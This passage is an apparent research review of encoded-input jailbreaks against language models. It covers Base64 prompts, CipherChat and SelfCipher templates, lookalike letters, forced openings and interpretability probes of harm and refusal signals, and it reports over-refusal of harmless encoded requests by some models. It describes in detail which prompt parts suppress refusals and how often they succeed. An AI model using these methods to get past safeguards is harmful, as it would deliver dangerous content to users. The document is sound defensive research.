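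GPT-4 and Claude both correctly answered the harmless question about unicorns when it arrived in Base64 without instructions, so inability to read Base64 does not explain the low rates for the other versions. GPT-4 refused 81% of the harmful requests sent that way, and Claude refused 94%. Most of these refusals were probably genuine, because Wei and colleagues labeled unclear replies separately, as they did with every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to bare Base64. Claude's safety training therefore seems to have worked quite well on Base64 requests that came without instructions on how to reply.

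GPT-4 gave five harmful answers to bare Base64 and one to plain English. This is weak evidence that an encoding can cause compliance by itself. If Base64 made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance between 13% and 22% of the time, depending on how many requests succeeded in both forms.

The instruction to reply in Base64 may matter because an English refusal would violate it, or because it discourages the model from first restating the request in English. Wei and colleagues did not test an instruction that allowed an English restatement but required the rest of the reply in Base64, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

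They also conclude that encoded input matters more than encoded output. Their counts hardly support this, since encoding only the input produced one more harmful answer than encoding only the output on GPT-4, and one fewer on Claude.

The last row of the table adds two rules that Wei and colleagues had also tested separately in plain English. To see whether the parts strengthened one another, suppose that each had an independent chance of success. The combined prompt would then fail only when all three parts failed, so its expected rate on GPT-4 would be

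1 − (1 − 0.34)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.61

GPT-4's actual rate was 56%, which is no evidence of an extra effect from combining the parts. It doesn't rule one out, because the parts probably succeeded on some of the same easier requests, which would bring the expected rate below 61%.

Claude's expected rate was about 47% and its actual rate was 66%. Used alone, Base64 had worked on 12 requests, the ban on refusal words on five, and the required opening on none, so the three parts could separately account for at most 17 requests. The combined prompt got harmful answers to 21, so at least four requests succeeded only when the prompt combined several parts.

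Wei and colleagues did not test the opening and the ban together in plain English, so their results cannot show how much of either rate depended on Base64. The results do show that instructions matter when the encoding stays the same. Adding further rules on style and format raised GPT-4's rate to 69% and then 94%, while Claude's rose to 84% and then fell to 81%.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the encoding cancelled the effect of the instructions. In plain English, each of the two rules got harmful answers to 28% of the requests, but the combined prompt in Base64 got no harmful answers, and every reply was unclear.

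### CipherChat with and without a cipher

The CipherChat template from Yuan and colleagues gave the model the role of a cipher expert and three demonstrations with unsafe answers, whereas the Base64 prompts contained no role or demonstrations.

The researchers also built SelfCipher, a version with no encoding. Its template tells the model it is an expert in "Cipher Code" but never defines the term, and the demonstrations, questions and replies are all in ordinary language. SelfCipher therefore works as a control for the template, although the researchers introduced it to draw out a cipher hidden inside the model.

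The table gives the unsafety rate for a June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 199 crime-related questions in English. Without a template, the rate was zero.

| Template | Morse code | Caesar cipher | ASCII codes | SelfCipher (no encoding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and unsafe demonstrations | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
| Unsafe demonstrations, no role | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 1.0% |
| Role, no demonstrations | Few valid replies | Few valid replies | 6.5% | 3.0% |
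| Role and safe demonstrations | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The top two rows compare the role with the encoding, with the unsafe demonstrations unchanged. With neither a role nor an encoding, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 1.0% of the time. Adding the role raised this to 70.9%, and adding the Caesar cipher instead raised it to 52.8%. With both, the rate was 73.4%. Either one alone was therefore enough to make unsafe replies common. The template without a cipher produced nearly all of the 73-percentage-point increase from the plain questions to the full Caesar prompt, so comparing only those two conditions would wrongly credit the whole increase to the cipher.

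The small gain from using both the role and the cipher may partly reflect a ceiling. Some questions in the set are mild, such as one asking whether a person can buy fake money online, and a model could answer them safely even with its refusals fully suppressed. If about 70% is close to the maximum for these questions, the results cannot show how much combining the two would help on harder ones.

The paper is also not entirely clear about what the researchers removed along with the role. They call the removed text "the instruction prompt", which may include the lesson on the cipher. They kept the encoded demonstrations, which also show the model that it should answer in code.

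Whether an encoding can succeed without the role depends on the model and the language. When the questions were in Chinese and encoded in UTF, a standard way of storing characters as numbers, removing the role cut GPT-4's unsafety rate from 46.2% to 2.5%. On the same questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell only from 39.2% to 36.7%.

With some encodings, the demonstrations mattered more than the role. When safe demonstrations replaced the unsafe ones, GPT-4's rate with ASCII codes fell from 68.3% to 2.0%, although the role and the encoding remained. With safe demonstrations, the rate was still 25.6% for the Caesar cipher and 39.7% for Morse code, compared with 1.0% for SelfCipher. The Caesar and Morse encodings therefore contributed something that the role and the safe demonstrations did not.

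This is the best evidence in the study for mismatched generalization. In another example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's unsafety rate on Chinese questions in UTF was 43.7% with safe demonstrations, slightly higher than with unsafe ones.

The ASCII result is harder to explain on that view. Human annotators judged all of GPT-4's sampled ASCII replies natural and relevant, compared with 94% for Caesar and 86% for Morse, so GPT-4 could communicate in ASCII at least as well as in the other two codes. If it complied whenever it could read a code that safety training had not covered, safety training must have covered ASCII codes much better than Caesar or Morse, and outsiders cannot check this. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have decoded ASCII more completely and so recognised more of the harmful requests.

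CipherChat also did not test the encoding alone. Even when the demonstrations were safe, the template contained a role, an instruction to answer in code and three examples of questions being answered. The 25.6% for Caesar therefore shows only what the cipher adds to those instructions.

The model must still be able to read the encoding for the jailbreak to work. Yuan and colleagues invented ciphers by mapping letters at random, so that the model could not have seen them in pretraining. These ciphers failed even with more than ten demonstrations.

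Models that could read an encoding did not always give unsafe replies. Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the ASCII prompts, and none were unsafe, even though the prompts assigned it a role and included unsafe demonstrations. Falcon-Chat 180B, an open model, could not communicate in either of the ciphers tested on it, yet 70% of its SelfCipher replies were unsafe. The study gives no plain-text baseline for Falcon, so part of that rate may reflect weak safety training.

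### A secret cipher or an imitated pattern

SelfCipher uses ordinary text, so its success is hard to explain by the idea that unusual text gets past safety training. Yuan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that mismatched generalization can come from the situation a prompt describes as well as from the form of its text. Safety training mostly takes place in natural language, so telling a model to communicate in something else might make its refusals less reliable, even if the conversation continues in English.

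They support this by changing the code's name from "Cipher Code" to "English", which reduced GPT-4's unsafety rate from 70.9% to 1.0%. In a separate check with a single harmful question, GPT-4 complied when the template used a made-up word or the phrase "fake language", but refused when it used "human language".

Their other explanation is that language models have their own "secret cipher", which the words "Cipher Code" can activate. Earlier research had suggested that some language models treat apparent nonsense as meaningful. With the SelfCipher prompt, GPT-4 also produced strings of scrambled letters, digits or punctuation in the style of the user's message. Without the prompt, it normally declined.

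The strings are weak evidence for a secret cipher. The paper gives no way to decode them, so they may only show GPT-4 copying the style of its input. The replies in the main test were also uncoded, and annotators judged 96% of the sampled SelfCipher replies in English to be natural and relevant.

A simpler explanation relies only on the role and the demonstrations. The template never defines "Cipher Code", so a model can learn the term's meaning only from the three demonstrations, each of which shows an assistant answering a harmful question in ordinary language. An instruction to answer "in Cipher Code" may therefore lead the model to answer harmful questions in the same way. If the template specifies "English" instead, the model doesn't need the demonstrations to interpret the term, and a refusal in English satisfies the instruction.

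This account fits most of the results. It predicts that SelfCipher needs both the role and the unsafe demonstrations, and GPT-4's rate was 3.0% or lower when either was missing. It also predicts that safe demonstrations would make the undefined code harmless, which they did, and that an invented name would work as well as "Cipher Code". If the name alone activated a hidden cipher, the role should have had a large effect even without demonstrations.

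One result fits less well. In the Chinese version, 9.6% of replies were still unsafe after "Chinese" replaced "Cipher Code", compared with 0.5% for GPT-4 with unsafe demonstrations and no role. Telling the model that it was an expert in Chinese and should communicate in Chinese thus seems to have had some effect even without an undefined code.

Some replies outside the crime category show imitation more directly. GPT-4 normally gave a sensible answer about eye strain when asked whether long use of a mobile phone could harm eyesight, but under SelfCipher its answer was sarcastic and hostile. Copying the tone of toxic demonstrations can explain this change, while a failure to refuse cannot, because the question contained nothing to refuse. The highest unsafety rates in the study, close to 100%, were for insults, unfairness and mental health, where a cruel reply to an ordinary message could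 count as unsafe.

An expert role alone also explains little of the compliance. With "English" in place of "Cipher Code", the template still cast GPT-4 as an expert and included the unsafe demonstrations, but it had almost no effect. In persona modulation, by contrast, a character's values can make harmful answers more likely without any demonstrations.

Both readings could be partly right. Imitation explains the SelfCipher results well, but the Caesar cipher and Morse code results less well. SelfCipher uses plain text, and safe demonstrations remove its effect, whereas unsafe replies remained fairly common with the other two even without harmful demonstrations.

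### Harmless requests in the same template

Neither study measured how often models refused harmless requests in the same format. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and found that only one, by Handa and colleagues, measured refusals of harmless encoded requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They sent each request in plain text, inside a template, and inside the same template with 21 Latin letters replaced by Cyrillic lookalikes. The template was a single sentence stating that the request used lookalike letters, with no role, demonstrations or instructions about the reply.

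They then calculated each model's harm gap, which is its refusal rate for harmful requests minus its refusal rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones has a gap of 1, and a model that refuses everything has a gap of 0. The drop in the gap from plain text to the template alone is due to the template, and any further drop is due to the changed letters. Each pair of figures in the table gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, then the rate for harmless ones.

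| Model | Plain text | Template alone | Template and lookalike letters | Gap lost to template | Gap lost to letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% | −0.12 | 0.21 |

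The template accounted for most of the loss in Llama and Tülu, while the letters accounted for nearly all of it in Qwen. In Mistral, the template slightly widened the gap, but this change is within the margin of error, as is the loss from the letters in Tülu.

These results do not show that the instructions overcame refusal, because the template barely reduced refusals of harmful requests. The largest drop was one percentage point, in Qwen, and Mistral refused many more harmful requests. The gap between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests nearly disappeared because the template raised its refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%.

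Llama may have learned to treat any mention of an encoding as a warning sign. It may also have reacted to the contradiction in the template-only version, which announced an encoding although all the letters were ordinary. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know why refusals stopped tracking the harmfulness of requests. They tested whether the model still represented harm internally, but withdrew the result after discovering that their classifier had partly learned to recognise individual requests.

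Some of the replies judged to be refusals only repeated the request or were irrelevant to it. Two other AI models checked a sample of 200 replies. One put an estimated 63% of the judged refusals in that category, and the other put 49% there.

Leaving out replies that repeated the coded text barely changed the harm gap for lookalike letters in any of the models, so repetition does not explain the whole effect. Poor decoding of the harmless requests doesn't explain it either. Three of the models decoded harmful and harmless requests about equally well, and Tülu decoded 78% of the harmless ones and 88% of the harmful ones.

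How the loss divides between the template and the letters depends partly on the scale used to measure it. When a model already refuses 99% of harmful requests, any rise in refusals of harmless requests must narrow the gap. In log-odds, the gap between Llama's two refusal rates fell from 4.8 in plain text to 3.0 with the template, and then to slightly below zero with the lookalike letters. The letters therefore narrowed the gap more than the template did on that scale. One or two different replies would change these log-odds figures considerably, but the 0.67 and 0.17 still should not be treated as fixed shares of the cause.

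Zhang and colleagues also tested a disguise that looks much more like a jailbreak. They wrote the requests in mathematical bold letters, a separate set of Unicode characters, with a corresponding announcement. Llama then refused only 59% of harmful requests and Tülu only 44%, compared with over 90% in plain text. Tülu also refused fewer harmless requests, at 6%. The bold letters themselves are the more likely cause, since the announcement about lookalike letters had not reduced either model's refusals of harmful requests. This is not certain, because the researchers did not test the announcement about bold letters by itself. A lower refusal rate also does not show that the answers were harmful.

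An encoding can therefore make a model refuse too many requests or too few. Llama refused almost every request written in lookalike letters. When requests were in bold letters, it refused fewer harmful ones and more harmless ones than in plain text. Both encodings are fairly easy for these models to read, so readability cannot explain why their effects differ.

### Different templates, models and measures

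The studies' prompts discouraged refusal to very different degrees. The template from Zhang and colleagues only described the text, so the model could refuse in plain English without breaking any instruction. In the log-odds formula, such a template should barely change the reference-and-helpfulness term. Wei and colleagues restricted how the model could reply, and the CipherChat template went further by giving the model harmful answers to imitate. Unsurprisingly, then, the template mattered a lot for GPT-4 in CipherChat but did not reduce harmful refusals in the open models.

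The surrounding instructions caused much of GPT-4's compliance in 2023, since SelfCipher, which uses no encoding, produced unsafe replies to most crime questions. The encoding also had a separate effect, which was clearest when Caesar cipher and Morse code prompts included safe demonstrations. These results are evidence against explanations that rely on only one of the two.

The models also differed greatly in size and training. GPT-4 was a leading commercial model in 2023, while the four open models were small versions from 2024. In a component test in *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025), encoding was also crucial for some models and made little difference for others. An average across models would hide this variation. None of the three comparisons included a leading model from 2025 or 2026.

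Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers classified replies. If a model only repeats the coded request, Wei and colleagues would label the reply unclear, Zhang and colleagues would count it as a refusal, and CipherChat would keep it in the denominator of the unsafety rate and probably count it as safe. The same behaviour could therefore look like confusion in one study and caution in another. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that a missing answer is not a successful refusal, and that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable.

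The studies also set a low standard for a harmful answer. Wei and colleagues ignored accuracy, and the CipherChat judge looked for toxicity. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* uses a stricter score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A garbled or vague reply scores close to zero even if the model doesn't refuse. When the researchers applied this score to 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B, most scored much lower than their original papers had reported. They also observed that unusual encodings often seemed to make replies worse.

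## Whether the model recognises harm and complies anyway

When a model answers a harmful encoded request, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and complied anyway. The replies can look the same in both cases. Researchers with access to the model's activations can try to distinguish the cases by looking for a harm signal, a pattern of activity that differs between harmful and harmless requests.

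If safety training did not carry over to encoded text, the harm signal should be weak on such text, or present without triggering refusal. If competing objectives explain the jailbreak, the signal should be about as strong as in plain text, but other pressures should outweigh it. A weak signal in encoded text that the model can read would therefore count against competing objectives, while a strong signal would fit both explanations, because training may have taught the model to refuse recognised harm only when the request is in plain text.

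### How to separate the explanations

The log-odds formula shows what else researchers would need to measure. Suppose the safety term is the strength of the harm signal, m, multiplied by the strength of its link to refusal, k:

log-odds of refusing = reference-and-helpfulness term + k × m

For the plain request in the earlier example, m could be 1 and k could be 5, which gives the same safety term of 5. The table shows three ways the model could stop refusing, again with invented numbers. The last column gives the chance of refusing after researchers raise the harm signal by 1.

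| Why the model complies | Reference-and-helpfulness term | Harm signal (m) | Link (k) | Chance of refusing | After raising m by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules outweigh refusal | −6.9 | 1 | 5 | 13% | 96% |
| The model barely registers the harm | −2.2 | 0.1 | 5 | 15% | 96% |
| The link to refusal is weak | −2.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 15% | 23% |

Measuring the harm signal is enough to identify a model that barely registers the harm, but it cannot distinguish format rules from a weak link, because m is 1 in both cases. Raising the signal can distinguish them, because refusal returns if the link is intact but hardly changes if the link is weak. Researchers would also need to raise the signal on harmless requests, since a large enough change might make a model refuse anything.

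Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to barely register the harm in the word puzzle, since activating a bomb-making feature early could make it refuse at once.

### Probes, steering and the refusal direction

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a text, such as whether it is a harmful request, from a model's activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, while steering can show whether the model uses it.

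Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used steering to find the refusal direction. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations:

r = (1/|H|) Σ h(x) − (1/|B|) Σ h(x)

The first sum is over the harmful instructions, H, and the second is over the harmless ones, B. The activation h(x) comes from one layer and one position in the text. If the harmful average were (4, 1) and the harmless average (1, 1), r would be (3, 0). Removing that direction from an activation of (2, 5) would leave (0, 5).

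Arditi and colleagues calculated r at every layer and at each position between the instruction and the reply. They kept the version that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

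Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a different direction for each, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) describes other research that found families of directions, each able to control refusal.

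It is also unclear what such a direction represents. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions, but models usually refuse the harmful ones, so the difference could reflect harm, the decision to refuse, or both. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares requests that a model refused with those it did not. This ties the direction more closely to behaviour, but most refused requests are still harmful, so the direction could still partly reflect harm.

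### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues reported a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a different refusal direction just after it, in the markers that come before the reply.

Steering along the harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of the instruction. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal, but the model still represented the request as harmful.

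*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also found that a model may judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it. This might explain why Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly all harmless requests written in lookalike letters.

*HARC* (2026) found the same separation in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harm and refusal differed most in the late layers. The study also measured both signals during the reply, because a model might still recognise harm after a jailbreak bypasses the refusal signal in the prompt. The results suggest that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present.

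This separation makes it possible for a model to recognise harm and comply anyway, but it does not explain why the refusal signal is weak in a given case. Format rules could suppress that signal, or safety training might never have linked it to harm in that kind of text.

### A shared jailbreak vector

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a mechanism common to different plain-text jailbreaks. They used Vicuna 13B v1.5, an open model that is fairly easy to jailbreak, with 352 harmful requests and 24 types of jailbreak. They left out Base64 and ROT13.

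For each jailbreak type, the researchers calculated a jailbreak vector, the average difference between a model's activations for a request with the jailbreak and for the same request without it. They then took 20 successful prompts from each of the 12 main types and subtracted one type's vector while the model answered.

On average across all combinations of the 12 vectors and 12 types, about 3% of the prompts still succeeded. About 79% succeeded with a random vector of the same size, and about 38% with a vector made from Italian translations, which rarely worked as jailbreaks. The Italian result suggests that part of the effect is not specific to jailbreaks, but the jailbreak vectors reduced the success rate much more than either control.

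Ball and colleagues also measured how closely the model's activations matched a harmfulness direction. The similarity was 0.55 for harmful requests without a jailbreak, and most of the effective jailbreaks lowered it considerably. On its face, this suggests that many jailbreaks succeed because the model represents the request as less harmful.

However, a low harm signal did not always mean that the jailbreak succeeded. Removing the vowels from a request made the similarity negative, but this attack succeeded less than 20% of the time. Vicuna sometimes failed to understand these requests, and a model cannot register harm in a request it doesn't understand. The same problem would affect any measurement on encoded text.

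The results also do not match the usual classification of jailbreaks. Banning refusal words is a standard example of competing objectives, so it should leave the harm signal intact, but it lowered the signal substantially. Asking for JSON, which Wei and colleagues class under mismatched generalization, often left the signal relatively high. Ball and colleagues point out that the JSON result fits both views.

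The drop that Ball and colleagues found under the ban on refusal words may partly depend on where they measured it. In their published example, the signal is weaker on the marker that introduces the assistant's reply, which is where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. Part of what Ball and colleagues interpreted as reduced recognition of harm may therefore be a weaker refusal signal.

### Whether probes transfer between jailbreaks

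Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found less in common between jailbreaks. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 types of attack and 300 harmful requests, and tested them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether each attempt would succeed.

When the training data included every type of attack, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attack types out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on the omitted type. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was the Mistral model, whose probes transferred better.

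Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt. This can be consistent with the shared vector, because subtracting a jailbreak vector may push a model back towards refusal however the jailbreak worked. Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed is a harder test of a shared cause, because the probe has to detect what made each jailbreak work.

The probes predicted jailbreak success rather than harm, so they do not show whether the models recognised the harm in the requests they answered. They do show that a probe that works on familiar jailbreaks may fail on a new type. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a probe developed on plain-text jailbreaks will work on ciphers.

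### Forced openings

The clearest evidence that a model can recognise harm and still comply comes from Kwon's July 2026 study of forced openings, in which the reply is made to begin with a phrase of agreement. Kwon trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the prompt, and its AUC was at least 0.990 in all four main models.

The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests and the average harm score (0 to 1) of the requests it answered after the forced opening.

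| Model | Refused, no forced opening | Refused, forced opening | Harm score of answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

For comparison, harmless requests had an average harm score of 0.055 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The pattern also held in a model with 14 billion parameters, whose refusal rate fell from 100% to 15%. The requests it answered had an average harm score of 0.96.

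The forced opening could not have changed these scores because it comes after the prompt, and a language model's activations at one token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The study therefore shows that the harm signal was strong before the reply began, but not that it withstands an attack that could weaken it. A coded request can weaken the signal directly because the disguise is in the prompt itself.

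Kwon also checked whether the probe was only reacting to alarming words. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful requests without such words had almost the same average score as those with them (0.982 and 0.983), and the model refused every request in both groups. But the probe was sensitive to phrasing. Its average score was only 0.49 on unsafe requests from a different collection, so a low score on unfamiliar text may reflect the probe's limits rather than the model's failure to recognise harm.

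Kwon then raised the harm signal during the reply, which tests its link to refusal. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this increased refusals of 100 harmful requests from at most 7% to 48%, while random changes of the same size averaged 14%. Refusals of harmless requests reached only 12%. The harm signal could therefore still cause refusal to some extent, which fits the case in which other pressures outweigh refusal.

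In a related test, raising the signal over the first half of the reply restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as often as raising it throughout. Raising it over the second half restored refusal in only 6% of cases, even at twice the strength.

A broader intervention worked better. Kwon used 260 requests to calculate the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied, then added that difference to the activations early in its replies to 100 new requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B then refused 74% of the new requests, compared with none after a random change to its activations. Phi-3-mini refused 69%, compared with 2%. The larger effect suggests that refusal depends on more than the harm direction.

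For forced openings in plain text, these results support competing objectives in a limited sense. The harm signal is present and still connected to refusal, but the tendency to continue a reply outweighs it. Llama-3.1-8B also kept some ability to refuse when steered with a compliant persona, but that test did not measure the harm signal separately.

### The missing measurement on encoded requests

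Kwon also ran the harm probe on several kinds of disguised request in an exploratory test. The harm signal stayed strong under role-play but collapsed on Base64, Morse code and reversed text. The small models could not decode those three, so this result doesn't help to decide between the two views.

A useful test needs encoded text that the model can read. Zhang and colleagues used lookalike letters. They trained a probe on the activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in plain text, then applied it to the encoded versions. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models, which seemed to show that the encoding left the harm signal intact.

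The flaw was that the test requests were encoded copies of the training requests. When a model can decode a request, its activations for the encoded version are close to those for the plain version. The probe could therefore label each encoded request by matching it to the plain version it was trained on, without detecting harm.

The researchers discovered the problem and withdrew the result after training the probe on some requests and testing it on the encoded versions of others. Its scores fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, and for every model the score was lower than on new requests in plain text. The lowest score was below the 0.654 that the researchers got by using only the length of each request, which helped identify harmful requests because they were slightly longer on average.

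An ordinary significance test would not have revealed the flaw. For a related probe, 14 of 15 encodings passed such a test, but only two remained when Zhang and colleagues required the probe to do clearly better than it did on encodings the model could not read.

The lower scores are weak evidence that the encoding weakened the harm signal, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim this. They had only 100 requests of each kind and did not test whether changing the signal would affect refusal. They note that the remedy depends on whether the signal was weakened. If it is intact but unused, developers need to reconnect it to refusal, whereas if it is degraded, they may need more or better safety data.

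*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest successful measurement. The researchers trained a probe on plain-text conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, some of which involved harmful requests about biology, and then tested it on five ciphers. The model could not read the ciphers at first, and the probe's AUC was about 0.60. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to decode them, without retraining the probe, the AUC rose to as much as 0.989, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

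This is good evidence that a harm signal learned from plain text can carry over to a cipher once the model can read it. The test conversations were also separate from those used to train the probe, which avoids the flaw Zhang and colleagues found. If the result holds for ciphers that models learn in pretraining, it would be evidence against the version of mismatched generalization in which a model can read the text but does not detect the harm.

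However, He and colleagues did not measure refusal, so their results do not show whether the harm signal still triggered it. They also applied their probe to whole conversations, including the model's replies, so it may have detected harmful content in a reply rather than the model's recognition of harm before it replied. In some of their test sets, the harmless examples were ordinary chats on other subjects, so a probe could partly separate them from the harmful examples by topic.

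No published study appears to have measured both harm and refusal signals for encoded requests that a model can read and answers, which would be the decisive measurement for encoded-input jailbreaks. One reason is that the models that decoded best in 2023 and 2024 were commercial ones whose activations outsiders could not inspect, while many small open models could not read common ciphers.

Some open models now look suitable for testing this. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Tülu 3 decoded mathematical bold letters perfectly but often failed to refuse harmful requests written in them. The model gpt-oss-20b often gave unsafe replies to requests in ROT13. Researchers could train a probe to detect harm in plain requests and test it on encoded versions of different requests before the reply begins. They could then raise the harm signal with and without the template.

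## Which kinds of safety training close the weakness

If encoded requests succeed because safety training did not cover them, adding refusals in more formats should fix the problem mostly for those formats. If they succeed because instructions outweigh refusal, training a model on which goal comes first should help with many kinds of prompt, including kinds not in the training data. The effects of a remedy can therefore distinguish the two explanations, though most remedies change several things at once.

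### Claude v1.3 and role-play

In 2023, Claude v1.3 resisted role-play much better than OpenAI's models, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Wei and colleagues tested four role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website. The table shows how often each prompt got harmful answers to their 32 requests, and whether Claude still answered the harmless question about unicorns.

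| Role | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | Claude answered harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immoral character | 97% | 75% | 0% | No |
| Unrestricted mode | 78% | 53% | 0% | Yes |
| Unrestricted mode, with a rant first | 97% | 50% | 9% | Yes |
| Remorseless confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% | No |

Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack on Claude had a success rate of zero, but their detailed results include three harmful answers to the prompt with the rant.

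Claude's resistance did not extend to encoded requests. The full Base64 prompt worked on it about as often as on GPT-4, and each of the 32 requests succeeded on Claude with at least one of the study's 28 prompts. On a larger set of 317 requests, the immoral-character prompt got harmful answers to 86% from GPT-4 and to none from Claude. A Base64 prompt with added rules on wording and style got harmful answers to 86% from GPT-4 and 89% from Claude.

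Role-play and encoding seem to exploit separable weaknesses, at least in one direction, because training almost eliminated the weakness to role-play without reducing the weakness to encoding. The study includes no model that had learned to resist encoding but not role-play. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows that pattern only because it could not read Base64.

However, the division does not fully match the two explanations. Rules that ban refusal words or restrict style also make following instructions conflict with refusing, yet they still worked on Claude for some requests. Claude seems to have learned to resist one kind of pressure rather than to put safety first in general. It also refused the unicorn question under two of the four roles, which suggests it had partly learned to refuse a style of prompt regardless of what the prompt asked. That evidence comes from a single question, and nobody outside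 Anthropic could compare Claude before and after the training.

### The stages of Tülu 3

Tülu 3 allows a before-and-after comparison because its makers released the model after each stage of training. The stages were, in order, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Zhang and colleagues sent each version the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, in plain text and in lookalike letters. They calculated the harm gap for each format.

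| | Supervised | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | 100% / 45% | 96% / 17% | 96% / 16% |
| Plain text: harm gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Lookalike letters: harmful / harmless refused | 99% / 79% | 90% / 61% | 94% / 48% |
| Lookalike letters: harm gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Shortfall under lookalike letters | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

All of the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, which fell by 29 percentage points in plain text and 31 in lookalike letters. Refusals of harmful requests started at 99% or more and fell slightly. Tülu's makers had added harmless examples to reduce needless refusals, and the benefit carried over to the disguised text. The harm gap for lookalike letters rose by 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gap for plain text rose almost as much, so the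 gap for lookalike letters remained about as far short of it as before.

That shortfall could support the coverage view. General safety training helped in both formats but left a gap between them, so closing it may require examples in the disguised format. But the coverage view was meant to explain why models answer harmful requests, and Tülu refused 94% of them in lookalike letters. The part of the training that did not fully transfer was answering harmless requests. In the final model, most of the loss also came from the sentence announcing the encoding, not from the letters, so harmless examples with such announcements might help more than examples with unusual letters.

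The competing-objectives explanation barely applies here because the template gave no instructions about the reply. Its supporters would not expect training on priorities to close this shortfall, and the study did not include such training.

The largest gain under lookalike letters came in the last training stage, which concentrates on checkable tasks such as mathematics problems, so extra safety examples are unlikely to have caused it. Part of the gain could be noise, since there were only 100 requests of each kind. Two other disguises showed similar overall gains, but Zhang and colleagues do not rely on those results because so many replies merely repeated the disguised text.

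### Telling a model that safety comes first

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the competing-objectives view more directly in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*. They argue that jailbreaks succeed because ordinary training never makes clear whether helpfulness or safety takes priority. They tried to set this priority through a prompt and, separately, through training.

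In the prompt, the researchers told the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, gave two worked examples, one harmless and one harmful, and asked for a short written analysis before the answer. For comparison, they used a simpler reminder not to produce harmful content that didn't rank the two goals. They combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions, for 1,000 tests per model. The table shows how often a June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave a harmful answer.

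| Type of jailbreak | No defence | Reminder | Safety-first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text, such as Base64 or missing vowels | 21.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
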